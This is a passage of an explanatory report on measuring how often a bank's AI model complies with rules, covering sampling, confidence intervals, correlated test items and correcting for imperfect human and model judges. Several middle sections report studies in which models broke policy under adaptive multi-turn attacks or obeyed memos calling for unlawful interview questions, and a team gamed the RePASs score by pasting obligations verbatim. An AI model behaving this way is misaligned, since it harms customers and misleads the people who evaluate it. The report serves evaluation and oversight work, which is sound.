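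A rate from a fixed test can describe either the questions in that test or the wider set of questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, treat these as separate quantities. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, uses "benchmark accuracy" for the test questions and "generalised accuracy" for the wider set. Generalised accuracy has a wider margin of error because a different draw of questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark's questions while the evidence is too weak to show which would do better on similar ones. Neither quantity is a traffic rate. For Compass, "similar questions" would mean more questions of the kind that Choi and colleagues generated.

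### Drawing a sample from the logs

To estimate a traffic rate, the bank needs a sampling frame, the list or stream of questions from which it draws the sample. The obvious frame is the log of every conversation in a stated period, such as September to November 2026. Conversations missing from the log can't enter the sample, so the bank should report how many conversations were excluded during redaction and how many questions a filter blocked before they reached the assistant.

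The bank then uses a random number generator to pick conversations, so that each has the same chance of being chosen. A reviewer who picks the ones that look suspicious will find more breaches, which is good supervision, but the breach rate in that sample doesn't estimate the rate across all conversations. The bank also has to decide whether to sample conversations or single answers. If it samples answers, a customer who asked 20 questions is 20 times as likely to appear as one who asked a single question.

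A simple random sample contains very few rare questions. If 2% of questions are prohibited requests, a sample of 500 will contain about ten. If the assistant handles eight of those ten properly, the margin of error on that 80% is about 25 percentage points, so the bank learns little about the requests it worries about most.

The solution is a stratified sample. The bank divides the log into strata, which are subgroups that it samples and reports separately, and draws enough questions from each. Suppose it draws 250 permitted questions and 250 prohibited ones, and the assistant handles 248 and 200 of them properly:

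- Permitted: 248 ÷ 250 = 99.2%
- Prohibited: 200 ÷ 250 = 80.0%, with a margin of about 5 points
- All 500 pooled: 448 ÷ 500 = 89.6%
- Reweighted to traffic: 0.98 × 99.2% + 0.02 × 80.0% = 98.8%

The bank shouldn't publish the 89.6% figure, because it describes neither the bank's customers nor any deliberate test. Stratifying makes the margin of error on the traffic rate slightly larger than it would be with 500 purely random questions, because fewer of the 500 come from the permitted stratum, which makes up nearly all the traffic.

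Someone first has to sort the log into strata, usually with a model, which will make mistakes. If the model labels disguised prohibited requests as permitted, a sample of 250 from the permitted stratum will probably contain few or none of them. The traffic rate is still valid because the bank sampled that stratum at random, but the 80% now covers only the prohibited requests that the model recognised, which are probably the easier ones.

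A bank that hasn't launched its assistant has no log to sample, but it can use the mix of questions its call centre receives, as long as it says so. People may ask a machine things they wouldn't ask a member of staff, so the bank should recalculate the rate after a month or two of real use.

### What narrow tests miss

Customers often ask questions that involve more than one policy, but people who write tests tend to go through a rulebook one rule at a time. Of the 1,000 real exchanges from Company M that Liu and colleagues studied, 47.6% involved more than one policy. The company's chatbots got 9.4% of the single-policy questions wrong. Testing only those questions would have given an accuracy of 91%, compared with 83% for all the exchanges.

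Liu and colleagues built a test generator called COPAL to fill this gap. It looks for policies that could apply to the same request but pull in different directions, in one of four ways:

- Part of the request is allowed and part is not.
- The assistant must check something, such as the customer's identity, before it answers.
- Some details in a record are open and others are confidential.
- The assistant must hand the customer over to another channel instead of continuing.

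COPAL then writes a natural question that raises the conflict.

To check that the combination of policies was causing the errors, Liu and colleagues also split each question into single-policy questions and tested five models on both versions. Error rates were 2.4% to 4.2% on the single-policy questions and 15.9% to 49.3% on the combined ones. The longest combined questions had almost the same error rate as the shortest. When a question involved several policies that didn't interact, the error rate was only 1.3%. The models evidently had trouble giving one part of an answer while withholding or delaying another.

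These error rates don't show how often errors occur in real traffic either, because COPAL looks for difficult combinations. Liu and colleagues measured how much the search matters by also generating questions in simpler ways, with 12 questions per company each time and the same two models answering. The error rate was 4.0% when the question writer saw only the policies and 31.9% with the full method. A tester can therefore raise the failure rate a lot just by searching harder, so the bank should publish how it wrote its questions next to the rate.

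Liu and colleagues also put 90 COPAL questions to three live city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the answers wrong. They say this does not estimate the error rate in natural traffic. The result shows that the problem isn't confined to invented companies.

Single-question tests also miss failures that appear when a user keeps trying. Varshney and colleagues tested six models on their 1,100 prohibitions. In single exchanges, the models clearly broke the policy in 0.2% to 3.9% of responses. The researchers then had an AI attacker plan a conversation of up to seven turns, starting with harmless questions and adapting to each reply. The failure rate rose to between 25.1% and 84.4%.

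The increase is real, but the two ranges count different things. The single-exchange rate is a share of responses, while the adversarial test counted a rule as broken if any of five attack strategies succeeded. GPT-4o had the lowest adversarial rate, at 25.1%. The attacks' average success rate per strategy could be from 5%, if only one strategy broke each of those rules, to 25%, if all five did. Even 5% is far above GPT-4o's 0.2% rate in single exchanges.

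The single-exchange failure rates would also be higher under a broader definition of failure. They include only responses that the judge gave the worst of five ratings. Including the second-worst rating raises the highest failure rate from 3.9% to 12.4%.

Varshney and colleagues also tested a third condition, ordinary conversations in which two to four permitted questions came before a prohibited one. Five of the six models failed no more often than in single exchanges, and the sixth model's failure rate rose from 3.9% to 7.9%. So most of the increase came from the attacker adapting, which a bank can't test for with a fixed list of questions.

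Pressure can also come from the organisation that uses the model. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether models obey American employment law when they prepare job interviews. Each of 18 models had to pick 25 interview questions for a given job from a list of 200, of which 50 are unlawful to ask, such as whether the candidate is pregnant. In some trials the prompt contained only details of the job. In others it also contained a memo, for example from a manager who wanted to know about candidates' home lives, or an internal policy that made such topics mandatory.

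Without a memo, no model averaged more than 6.6% unlawful selections. With the policy memo, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned off rose from 0% to 63.4%. Random picking would give 25%, so the model must have been following the memo. The rate for human resources professionals doing the same task rose from 1.2% to 11.6%. A detailed reminder of the law lowered their rate to 1.9% and also reduced violations in most models.

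These rates count questions, so an interview with two unlawful questions out of 25 has a rate of only 8%. A bank's equivalent of the memo might be a line in the assistant's standing instructions telling it to promote a certain fund. The test has to use exactly the same instructions as customers' conversations, and a rate measured before the bank added the line is out of date.

### Putting an interval around the rate

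Suppose the bank draws 200 conversations at random and 190 comply. The sample's compliance rate is 95%, but another 200 conversations would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the bank repeated the sampling many times, 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The textbook method gives the interval as *p* ± 1.96 standard errors, where *p* is the compliance rate among *n* answers and the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). If 190 of 200 answers comply, the interval is 92.0% to 98.0%. Miller (2024) recommends this method for model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and suggests reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

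The textbook formula for the standard error works well for large tests, but compliance tests are often small and the rates close to 100%. At 100%, the formula gives a standard error of zero. In Compass, for example, GPT-5 handled all 35 of the plain permitted questions for the invented bank correctly, so the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the problem by simulating thousands of small tests for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

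They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

- [*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 190 out of 200, this method gives 91.0% to 97.3%. For 35 out of 35, it gives 90.1% to 100%, a much more accurate description of what 35 questions can show. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for 190 out of 200 is 91.0% to 97.6%. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice. A bank that wants to be cautious in front of a regulator might prefer it because it is wider.

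With a result of 95%, the bank can fairly claim to have passed a 90% target, because the whole interval is above 90%. It can't claim to have shown that it meets a 95% target.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that calculates both the Wilson and the exact interval from a table of individual results. Both intervals assume that the answers are independent and that each one either passes or fails, so they don't suit scores with half marks. The software offers resampling methods for those.

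### When the sample contains no violations

A clean result still leaves room for violations. If the true violation rate is *v*, the chance that *n* independent random answers contain none is (1 − *v*)^*n*. The bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below *v* once this chance drops below 5%. The calculation can also allow for one violation:

| Violation rate is below | Answers needed, none in violation | Answers needed, one in violation |
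|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Showing that the violation rate is below 0.1% takes a sample of 2,995 answers without a violation. At 10,000 conversations a day, a rate just under 0.1% still means almost ten violations a day. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of conversations, so a bank with ten million conversations needs about the same sample as one with 100,000.

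The bank must choose the number of answers and the permitted number of violations before it starts. If it plans for 59 clean answers, finds a violation and continues to 93 answers, it has given itself two chances to pass, and the true confidence is below 95%. The calculation is also invalid if the bank finds a violation, fixes the assistant and tests it on the same questions again. Those questions are no longer a random sample, since the bank has adjusted the assistant to pass them.

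A team that applies this table to 299 generated probes and finds no violations can claim a violation rate below 1% only for questions from the same generator. The claim wouldn't cover customers' questions, and a more determined question writer might get a very different result.

### Repeated runs and comparisons

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the uncertainty in a rate has two sources: which questions the bank happened to draw, and which answers the model happened to give. Miller separates them in a formula. If each of *n* questions gets *K* answers, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

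- (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Repeating questions reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the system answering the same question differently each time. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

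New questions are a better use of the budget than repeats if they cost no more. In the same case, asking 1,000 questions once gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while asking 250 questions four times gives 2.2 points, although both tests need 1,000 answers. But compliance questions often cost much more than answers because a lawyer has to check each question, and in that case repeats are worth having.

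Repeating a question also shows how often a fault appears. If an assistant breaks a rule 2% of the time on one common question, a single run will probably miss it. The bank should repeat such questions with the settings customers get. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to make the results steadier, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and may shift the score.

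When two systems answer the same questions, the bank should compare them question by question. Suppose assistant A passes 475 of 500 questions and assistant B passes 465, a difference of two points. If the bank treats these as separate samples, the interval for the difference is −0.9 to 4.9 points, so B could be better. But if their results differed on only 20 questions, with A alone passing 15 and B alone passing five, the paired interval is 0.3 to 3.7 points, and A is probably better.

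Small leads between models are often inconclusive, even on large tests. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, three were too small to distinguish from chance, including one of 1.3 points. Chandrahas couldn't pair the models' answers question by question because the individual answers weren't public. Pairing might have shown that some of the three gaps were real. A vendor that claims a one-point lead on a few hundred compliance questions needs much more evidence than the two averages.

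### Related questions

All these calculations assume independent questions, but generated tests contain families of related ones. If an assistant fails one disguised version of a request, it will probably fail other versions of the same request, so the sixth version adds less information than a new request would. The standard correction is

- Effective number of questions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

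where *m* is the number of questions per family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. Compass has 2,843 disguised requests in families of up to six. If the correlation were 0.5, the divisor would be 1 + 5 × 0.5, or 3.5, and the 2,843 requests would be worth about 812 independent ones. The margin of error on GPT-5's 3.27% would grow from about 0.7 to 1.2 points.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, since Choi and colleagues don't report one, and real values vary a lot. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of about 0.74 between versions of the same school maths problem with different details. For programming tasks from the same software project, the typical correlation was about 0.04. At 0.74, Compass's disguised requests would be equivalent to about 605 independent ones, and at 0.04, to about 2,370.

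Qiu also showed that ignoring the problem understates the uncertainty. With 100 maths questions from 100 different templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals stayed the same width, so in the second case they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where treating each passage's questions as a family tripled the standard error.

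The usual remedy is to calculate the interval from whole families instead of single questions, which Chandrahas's software can do, but this requires many families. In Qiu's test with ten templates, the corrected intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When all the questions in a programming test came from one project, the intervals never contained it, because a single family gives no information about how families differ. Qiu's alternative is to estimate the correlation from earlier results or a small pilot and widen the interval accordingly. On the concentrated tests, these wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

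A bank can avoid most of this problem by using its budget to test more obligations, with fewer versions of each. If it draws whole conversations from its logs, each conversation is also a family, so 200 conversations with six replies each give less information than 1,200 independent replies. The three city chatbots had error rates from 43% to 53%, but these results don't support a reliable ranking. Each chatbot was asked only 30 questions, and the Wilson intervals for the best and the worst, 27% to 61% and 36% to 70%, overlap heavily. The 30 questions also came from at most eight combinations of policies, so the proper intervals are probably wider.

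### What financial auditors do differently

Financial auditors have long drawn conclusions about thousands of transactions from a small sample. In the United States, they follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to "less than 100 percent of the items" in a balance or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. That characteristic may be whether staff followed an internal control, such as getting a second signature on large payments. Under an archived footnote, PCAOB's *AU350 fn7*, sampling applies to tests that estimate the "rate of deviation from the prescribed controls".

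Auditors call this attribute sampling, because they check each item for a yes-or-no attribute. Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets the tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which the auditor could still rely on the control as planned. The auditor also estimates the expected deviation rate and decides how much risk of a wrongly favourable conclusion to accept. With a tolerable rate of 5%, a risk of 5% and no expected deviations, the sample is 59 items. If the auditor expects a deviation rate of about 1%, the sample is 93 items, of which one may be a deviation. These sample sizes match those in the table of clean answers because the mathematics is the same.

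Banks could copy three habits from auditors. Auditors define the population and check that it is complete before sampling from it. They also use an expected deviation rate to plan for a few failures. Without such an allowance, even a good assistant with a true violation rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing a test that permits no violations in 59 answers. Finally, auditors look into why each deviation happened, since one deliberate override may matter more than three forgotten signatures.

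The comparison is weakest on the tolerable rate. A missing signature doesn't mean the payment was wrong, and an auditor who finds too many missing signatures can rely less on the control and check more of the payments directly. When an assistant predicts a fund's return to a customer, the answer itself is a breach, so a tolerable rate can only help the bank decide when to take the assistant offline.

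Customers can also keep trying until the assistant fails, and tell each other what worked. One successful trick could raise the violation rate from 0.1% in October to 5% in November without any change to the assistant. Financial auditors also have to consider fraud, but the payments in last year's accounts don't change after the auditors have sampled them.

The other big difference is that an auditor uses a sample to draw a conclusion about a year that has ended, whereas the bank usually wants to draw one about the answers its assistant will give next. A random sample from November's logs is good evidence about November, but weaker evidence about January if the bank has since replaced the model, edited its instructions or added documents to its store. In that case, the bank should draw a new sample.

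## Deciding whether each answer complies

A judge has to mark each of the assistant's answers, and the result depends heavily on the judge. Liu and colleagues had five language models mark the same set of about 2,700 answers to questions from COPAL, their test generator. The most lenient judge found errors in 32.6% of the answers and the strictest in 69.7%.

To mark the answers, the bank can use people who know the rules, a language model, or an automatic score that compares texts by formula. People are by far the slowest. If reading an answer and checking it against the rule takes three minutes, two people who each mark the same 500 answers need 50 hours in total. But the bank needs some human marking whichever method it chooses, because it can only learn how good the other methods are by comparing their marks with people's.

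### Marking by people

The markers need a written rubric that defines a breach of each obligation, especially in borderline cases. For the ban on predicting returns, the rubric's writers should decide whether "this fund has tended to recover quickly" is a prediction before anyone marks the real sample. A trial run on 20 or 30 answers usually exposes cases that nobody thought of. It also helps if markers copy out the words that break the rule, so that someone else can check the verdict.

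Two people then mark every answer separately. They shouldn't know which system or version wrote it, or what the other person or a model judge decided. Reviewers who see a model's verdict may accept it without checking. When a financial institution tried out *ComplianceNLP*, the system that looks for gaps between regulations and a firm's policies, 34% of its analysts at first accepted the output without checking it independently. Weekly calibration exercises and a display of the system's confidence reduced this to 12%. To evaluate RegGuard, the question-answering system for Roche, Yang and colleagues used language models as the main judges and had compliance officers verify their work. That saves a lot of time, but if the officers can see the model's verdict first, their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict was right.

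When the two markers disagree, a third person with more authority decides. Before this step, the bank should calculate how often the markers agreed, since afterwards all disagreements will have been resolved.

The raw percentage of agreement flatters the markers when nearly all the answers comply. Suppose two compliance officers mark 200 answers and each fails 20, but only 10 of the failures are the same answers. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. Two people who each failed a tenth of the answers at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the markers achieved:

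- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This low value is a reason for caution, because the violation rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, depending on how the third person settles the 20 disputed answers.

### How far experts agree

Experts can agree much more closely on narrow questions. In *ComplianceNLP*, two compliance experts independently checked whether the source text supported 200 of the system's outputs, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.87. Kappa was 0.81 for labels of whether a firm's policy met an obligation fully, partly or not at all. It fell to 0.78 when annotators had to identify which other provision a clause referred to, mainly because some clauses refer to a provision without citing it.

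Broader legal questions are harder to judge. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as a credit-scoring tool. Each excerpt went to three of six people with legal training, some of them still students, who rated from 1 to 5 how probable it was that the system complied with a particular article of the EU's AI Act. One excerpt about credit scoring got ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Overall agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters and graded scales. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

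Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one consistently harsh and the other lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept both in the data because dropping raters after seeing their ratings makes it easy to inflate agreement artificially. A bank that finds such a pair in its trial run can retrain them before the real marking starts.

The excerpts describe AI systems, so these figures don't directly predict how well officers would agree about a chatbot's answers, but the contrast between them is still useful. Whether a passage supports a sentence usually has a fairly definite answer, while whether a risk-management process satisfies Article 9 depends on a law that the courts haven't yet interpreted. A bank can raise agreement by breaking a legal question like this into several questions about whether a passage supports a sentence, though the rate then measures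 compliance with the bank's own reading of the law.

### Scoring by formula

Automatic text scores take few resources to run and give the same result every time. The best-known one for regulatory questions is RePASs, which Gokhan and colleagues published with ObliQA, their set of questions about Abu Dhabi's financial rules. RePASs compares the system's answer, sentence by sentence, with the passages the system retrieved, so it needs no reference answer.

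The comparison relies on a small language model trained for natural language inference. Given two sentences, this model estimates the probability that the first entails the second (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither. RePASs then takes four steps:

1. Entailment. For each sentence of the answer, find the passage sentence most likely to entail it and note that probability. The entailment score is the average over the answer's sentences.
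2. Contradiction. Do the same with the probability of contradiction.
3. Obligation coverage. A classifier picks out the sentences in the passages that state obligations. An obligation counts as covered if at least one sentence of the answer entails it with a probability above 0.7. The score is the share of obligations covered.
4. Composite. RePASs = (entailment − contradiction + obligation coverage + 1) ÷ 3.

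Adding 1 and dividing by 3 keeps the result between 0 and 1, but it also gives 0.33 to an answer that says nothing relevant and so scores zero on all three parts.

RePASs measures accuracy only against the passages that the search step retrieved. If the bank's assistant retrieves the wrong rule and summarises it faithfully, the score will be high. The score also won't detect a forbidden prediction unless a retrieved passage happens to contradict it.

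The score, RePASs, is also easy to game, as *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) showed. In the RIRAG-2025 research contest, teams answered 446 hidden questions about the Abu Dhabi rules and were ranked by RePASs. The AUEB-Archimedes team entered three systems. The first ran the score's own obligation classifier over the retrieved passages and pasted together the sentences it identified as obligations, without trying to answer the question. The second had a language model rewrite each obligation as part of an answer. The third generated several complete answers, kept the one with the highest RePASs, removed sentences that seemed to contradict the passages and inserted missing obligations.

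| Answers | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations pasted together | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| Readable answers, selected and refined | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4o baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
| Obligations rewritten one at a time | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |

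The pasted text beat the human experts by almost nine points. This follows from the formula, because a sentence copied from a passage is entailed by itself, and a list of all the obligations covers all the obligations. Experts lose marks for putting things in their own words. (The 0.859 is the figure that Chasandras and colleagues credit to the inventors of the score. The paper by Gokhan and colleagues gives 0.810 for expert answers, with a lower entailment score and a higher contradiction score. Pasting wins either way.)

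Rewriting the same obligations in fresh words dropped the score from 0.947 to 0.562, below the baseline, so style strongly affects the score. Two other teams scored about 0.97 with components much like those of the pasted text. Chasandras and colleagues suspect that any system with a superhuman score may be exploiting the measure. Their readable system, at 0.639, ranked first among those below the human level, but it had also used RePASs to choose and edit its answers. A bank's development team shouldn't build its assistant using any judge, including a model, that will later be used to mark it.

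Deußer and colleagues still use the composite score, but they report its three parts alongside it because the parts can move in opposite directions. In their results, two small models had nearly the same composite score, 0.735 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and 0.725 for Qwen2.5. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill covered 88% of the obligations, with an entailment score of 0.69 and a contradiction score of 0.37, while Qwen2.5 covered 37%, with scores of 0.97 and 0.17. DeepSeek-R1-Distill included most of the obligations but got some of the content wrong, while Qwen2.5 said less and stayed closer to the text. A compliance officer would have a strong preference between the two models, but couldn't see the difference from the composite score alone.

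The component scores also explain why models given no passages scored within 0.011 of the full system. Without passages, Qwen2.5's obligation coverage fell from 0.301 to 0.169. Its contradiction score also fell, from 0.189 to 0.081, because vague statements contradict very little, and this nearly offset the lost coverage in the overall score. Only obligation coverage clearly separated answers based on the rulebook from those based on memory.

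### How well models judge

A language model can apply a rubric, so unlike RePASs, it can check for a forbidden prediction or a missing fee. On average, good models also come close to expert opinion. In *AIReg-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was within one point of the median expert's for 113 of the 120 excerpts. But some models were much too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher rating than the median expert on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate by every other measure.

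Agreement with experts is weak evidence that a judge catches violations, particularly when violations are rare. CompliBench tests directly whether judges catch them. Yang and colleagues (a different team from RegGuard's) simulated 318 customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance. Before each conversation, they secretly replaced about 30% of the steps in the agent's instructions with versions incompatible with the real guidelines. An agent that followed the altered instructions broke the real ones, so the researchers knew where each violation was without anyone having to look for it. The conversations averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

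GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the planted violations, depending on the industry, but labelled only 28% to 47% of conversations fully correctly. The second result makes it look less accurate than it was, because a conversation counted as correct only if every turn had the right verdict and the right guideline. A judge that got 92% of turns right, with independent errors, would get every turn right in only a quarter of conversations of that length.

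Choosing the wrong guideline was also GPT-5's most common mistake, but it often doesn't affect the compliance rate. In one example, the agent said goodbye politely after transferring a caller. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but the benchmark counted an error because GPT-5 matched the goodbye to the rule about transfers instead of the rule about ending calls. On turns without a violation, GPT-5 got both the verdict and the guideline right about 92% of the time, so its false-alarm rate, the share of compliant turns it wrongly flagged, was at most about 8%.

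The missed violations are more worrying. GPT-5 tended to accept behaviour that resembled what the guideline required. For example, it sometimes passed an airline's agent that carried on talking when it should have transferred the caller to a person. In healthcare, it missed that the agent had skipped steps such as asking for a document. When it wrongly failed compliant turns, it had added requirements that weren't in the guideline, such as exact wording where a paraphrase was allowed.

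These violations were harder to spot than ordinary ones, because the researchers kept an altered instruction only if a model judge had missed its effect. Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95% of the violations and got 49% to 57% of conversations fully right, while GPT-4o caught 51% to 57% of violations. A model with only 8 billion parameters caught 87% to 89% after training on 1,400 examples from the same generator. A model that small could help a bank that can't send its chats to an outside company, although a judge trained on planted violations may partly have learned how this generator plants them. Newer models would probably beat all of these figures, but a bank still has to measure how well its own judge performs.

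### Telling the judge what to look for

The instructions given to the judge can matter as much as the model. A judge that receives a whole rulebook has to work out which rules apply to the question, how they fit together, and whether the answer obeys them. Liu and colleagues do the first two steps in advance by writing a handling contract for every question, which lists what the answer must provide and what it must avoid. An answer is wrong if it omits anything required or includes anything forbidden.

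Suppose a customer who hasn't passed the bank's identity check asks for a branch's opening hours and the balance of an account. The contract would say:

- Provide: the opening hours, and a request to complete the identity check.
- Avoid: the balance, or any detail from which the customer could work it out.

A flat refusal fails this contract, and so does a helpful answer that gives the balance.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea by comparing a model judge with human labels on 200 answers, of which people had marked 115 as wrong and 85 as right. Using the full list of policies, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human labels on 56.5% of the answers, slightly less than the 57.5% it would have scored by failing every answer. With the contract, the same model agreed on 80.5%. It caught 80 of the 115 wrong answers instead of 30, while the number of right answers it marked as wrong rose from two to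 four.

A mistake in a contract makes every verdict on that question unreliable, so the contracts need checking too. Two language models reviewed a sample of 120 and agreed on every one. But two models can miss the same mistake, so a bank should have a compliance officer read at least the contracts for its most serious rules. The effort is reasonable for probes, which a bank uses many times. Questions from customer logs need new contracts for each sample, and whoever writes them should see the question but not the answer.

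### Changing the judge

A bank without human labels can at least check how much its rate depends on the judge by having another judge assess the same responses. Rhodes and Singer did this for BMMS, where the main judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave two other judges the same instructions and stored responses from seven models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 1,732 responses and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged 940.

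On average, the Google judge's compliance scores were 0.037 higher than the main judge's, and the OpenAI judge's were 0.098 lower. For one of the seven models, Gemma 2 9B, the highest and lowest of the three judges' scores were 0.216 apart. But the Google and OpenAI judges ranked the seven models in the same order, and the main judge's ranking differed only in swapping two models whose scores were 0.02 apart.

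Rhodes and Singer set a limit of 0.05 on how far a score may move when the judge changes. Most of their scores moved further than that, which they report as a failure. They recommend trusting the ranking and reporting each score with its range across judges. This works for a buyer comparing several products, but it is less help to a bank with a single assistant and a 90% target, because the bank needs the score itself to be accurate. On 40 probes of OpenAI's strictest rules, GPT-4o's violation rate was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on the judge.

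They also checked for favouritism, since Anthropic's judge had given two Anthropic models high scores. After they adjusted for each judge's overall severity, those two models' scores shifted by less than 0.05 under either of the other judges, and in no consistent direction. The Google judge was lenient overall but harsher than the main judge on Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash. There is little sign of favouritism in these results, but a bank still has good reason to avoid using the same model as assistant and judge, because it may misread a rule the same way in both roles.

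The bank needs human verdicts on some of the answers to find out which judges are right, because adding more judges won't show this. It can then use those verdicts to correct the compliance rate.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

The correction needs two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of compliant answers that it wrongly flags. The answers it flags are a mixture of the two:

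- Observed violation rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving this for the true rate gives

- True violation rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, under the name of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the judge with the contract caught 80 of 115 errors (a sensitivity of 69.6%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 85 correct answers (a false-alarm rate of 4.7%). It flagged 33.1% of answers over the whole COPAL test. The corrected error rate is (0.331 − 0.047) ÷ (0.696 − 0.047), or about 43.8%. As a check, if 438 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the judge would catch about 305 of them and wrongly flag about 26 of the other 562, for a total of 331, or 33.1%.

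The published 33.1% is therefore too low, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge when they call their rates conservative. But the same judge can also make a rate too high. If it flagged 7.6% of a bank's answers, the corrected violation rate would be 4.5%, because with few real violations to miss, false alarms outnumber misses. If a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flagged the same 7.6%, the corrected rate would be 9.6%, more than double, even though the two judges catch violations almost equally well. For an assistant that mostly complies, a low false-alarm rate matters more than high sensitivity.

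For the same reason, a judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) in a test doesn't show what its precision will be in real traffic. In the audit, 80 of the judge's 84 flags were correct, or 95%. At a true violation rate of 4.5%, only about 41% would be correct. At that rate, a bank that relied on a vendor's claim of 95% precision and disciplined staff or switched off features after each flag would be wrong more often than right.

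The five judges from the start of this section give a good test of the formula, because the audit covered all of them. The last column applies it to the rate that each judge observed:

| Judge | Errors caught, of 115 | False alarms, of 85 | Agreement with people | Observed error rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 4 | 80.5% | 32.6% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 2 | 83.0% | 33.4% | 44.4% |
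| GPT-5.5 | 115 | 38 | 81.0% | 69.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 10 | 87.0% | 46.2% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 19 | 81.0% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The observed rates span 37 percentage points, and the corrected rates span 11. Four of the five corrected rates lie between 42.9% and 46.3%. DeepSeek's is higher, but its margin of error from the audit is almost 10 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The table also shows how little we can learn from agreement rates. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 agree with people equally often, but one misses 30% of the errors, while the other catches every error and fails 45% of the good answers.

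### When the correction carries over

The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the full set of answers as on the audited ones. The share of violations can differ between the two sets, as it apparently did in COPAL, where the judge flagged 42% of the audited answers and 33.1% of the full set. But the violations have to be about as hard to spot in both. If a bank audits its judge on crude probes and then uses it on real chats, where breaches are subtler, the judge's sensitivity will be lower than the audit measured and the correction will be too small.

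The judge's mistakes can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In BMMS, the new judges agreed with the main judge on 82% to 85% of the Claude models' responses but on only 64% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Rhodes and Singer attribute this to weaker models producing more borderline responses. If error rates differ between models, applying the same correction to all of them can distort the comparison. Liu and colleagues audited at most 24 answers from each model, which is too few to estimate a separate correction for each model.

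The bank should therefore audit the judge on its own assistant's answers, and repeat the audit whenever it changes the assistant, the judge's model version or the judge's instructions. The correction moves the compliance rate towards the rate human markers would have given, so if the markers were too lenient, the corrected rate will be too high.

### The margin on a corrected rate

A corrected rate is less certain than the observed one, because the bank has estimated the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate from samples too. The usual approximation adds up all three sources of error:

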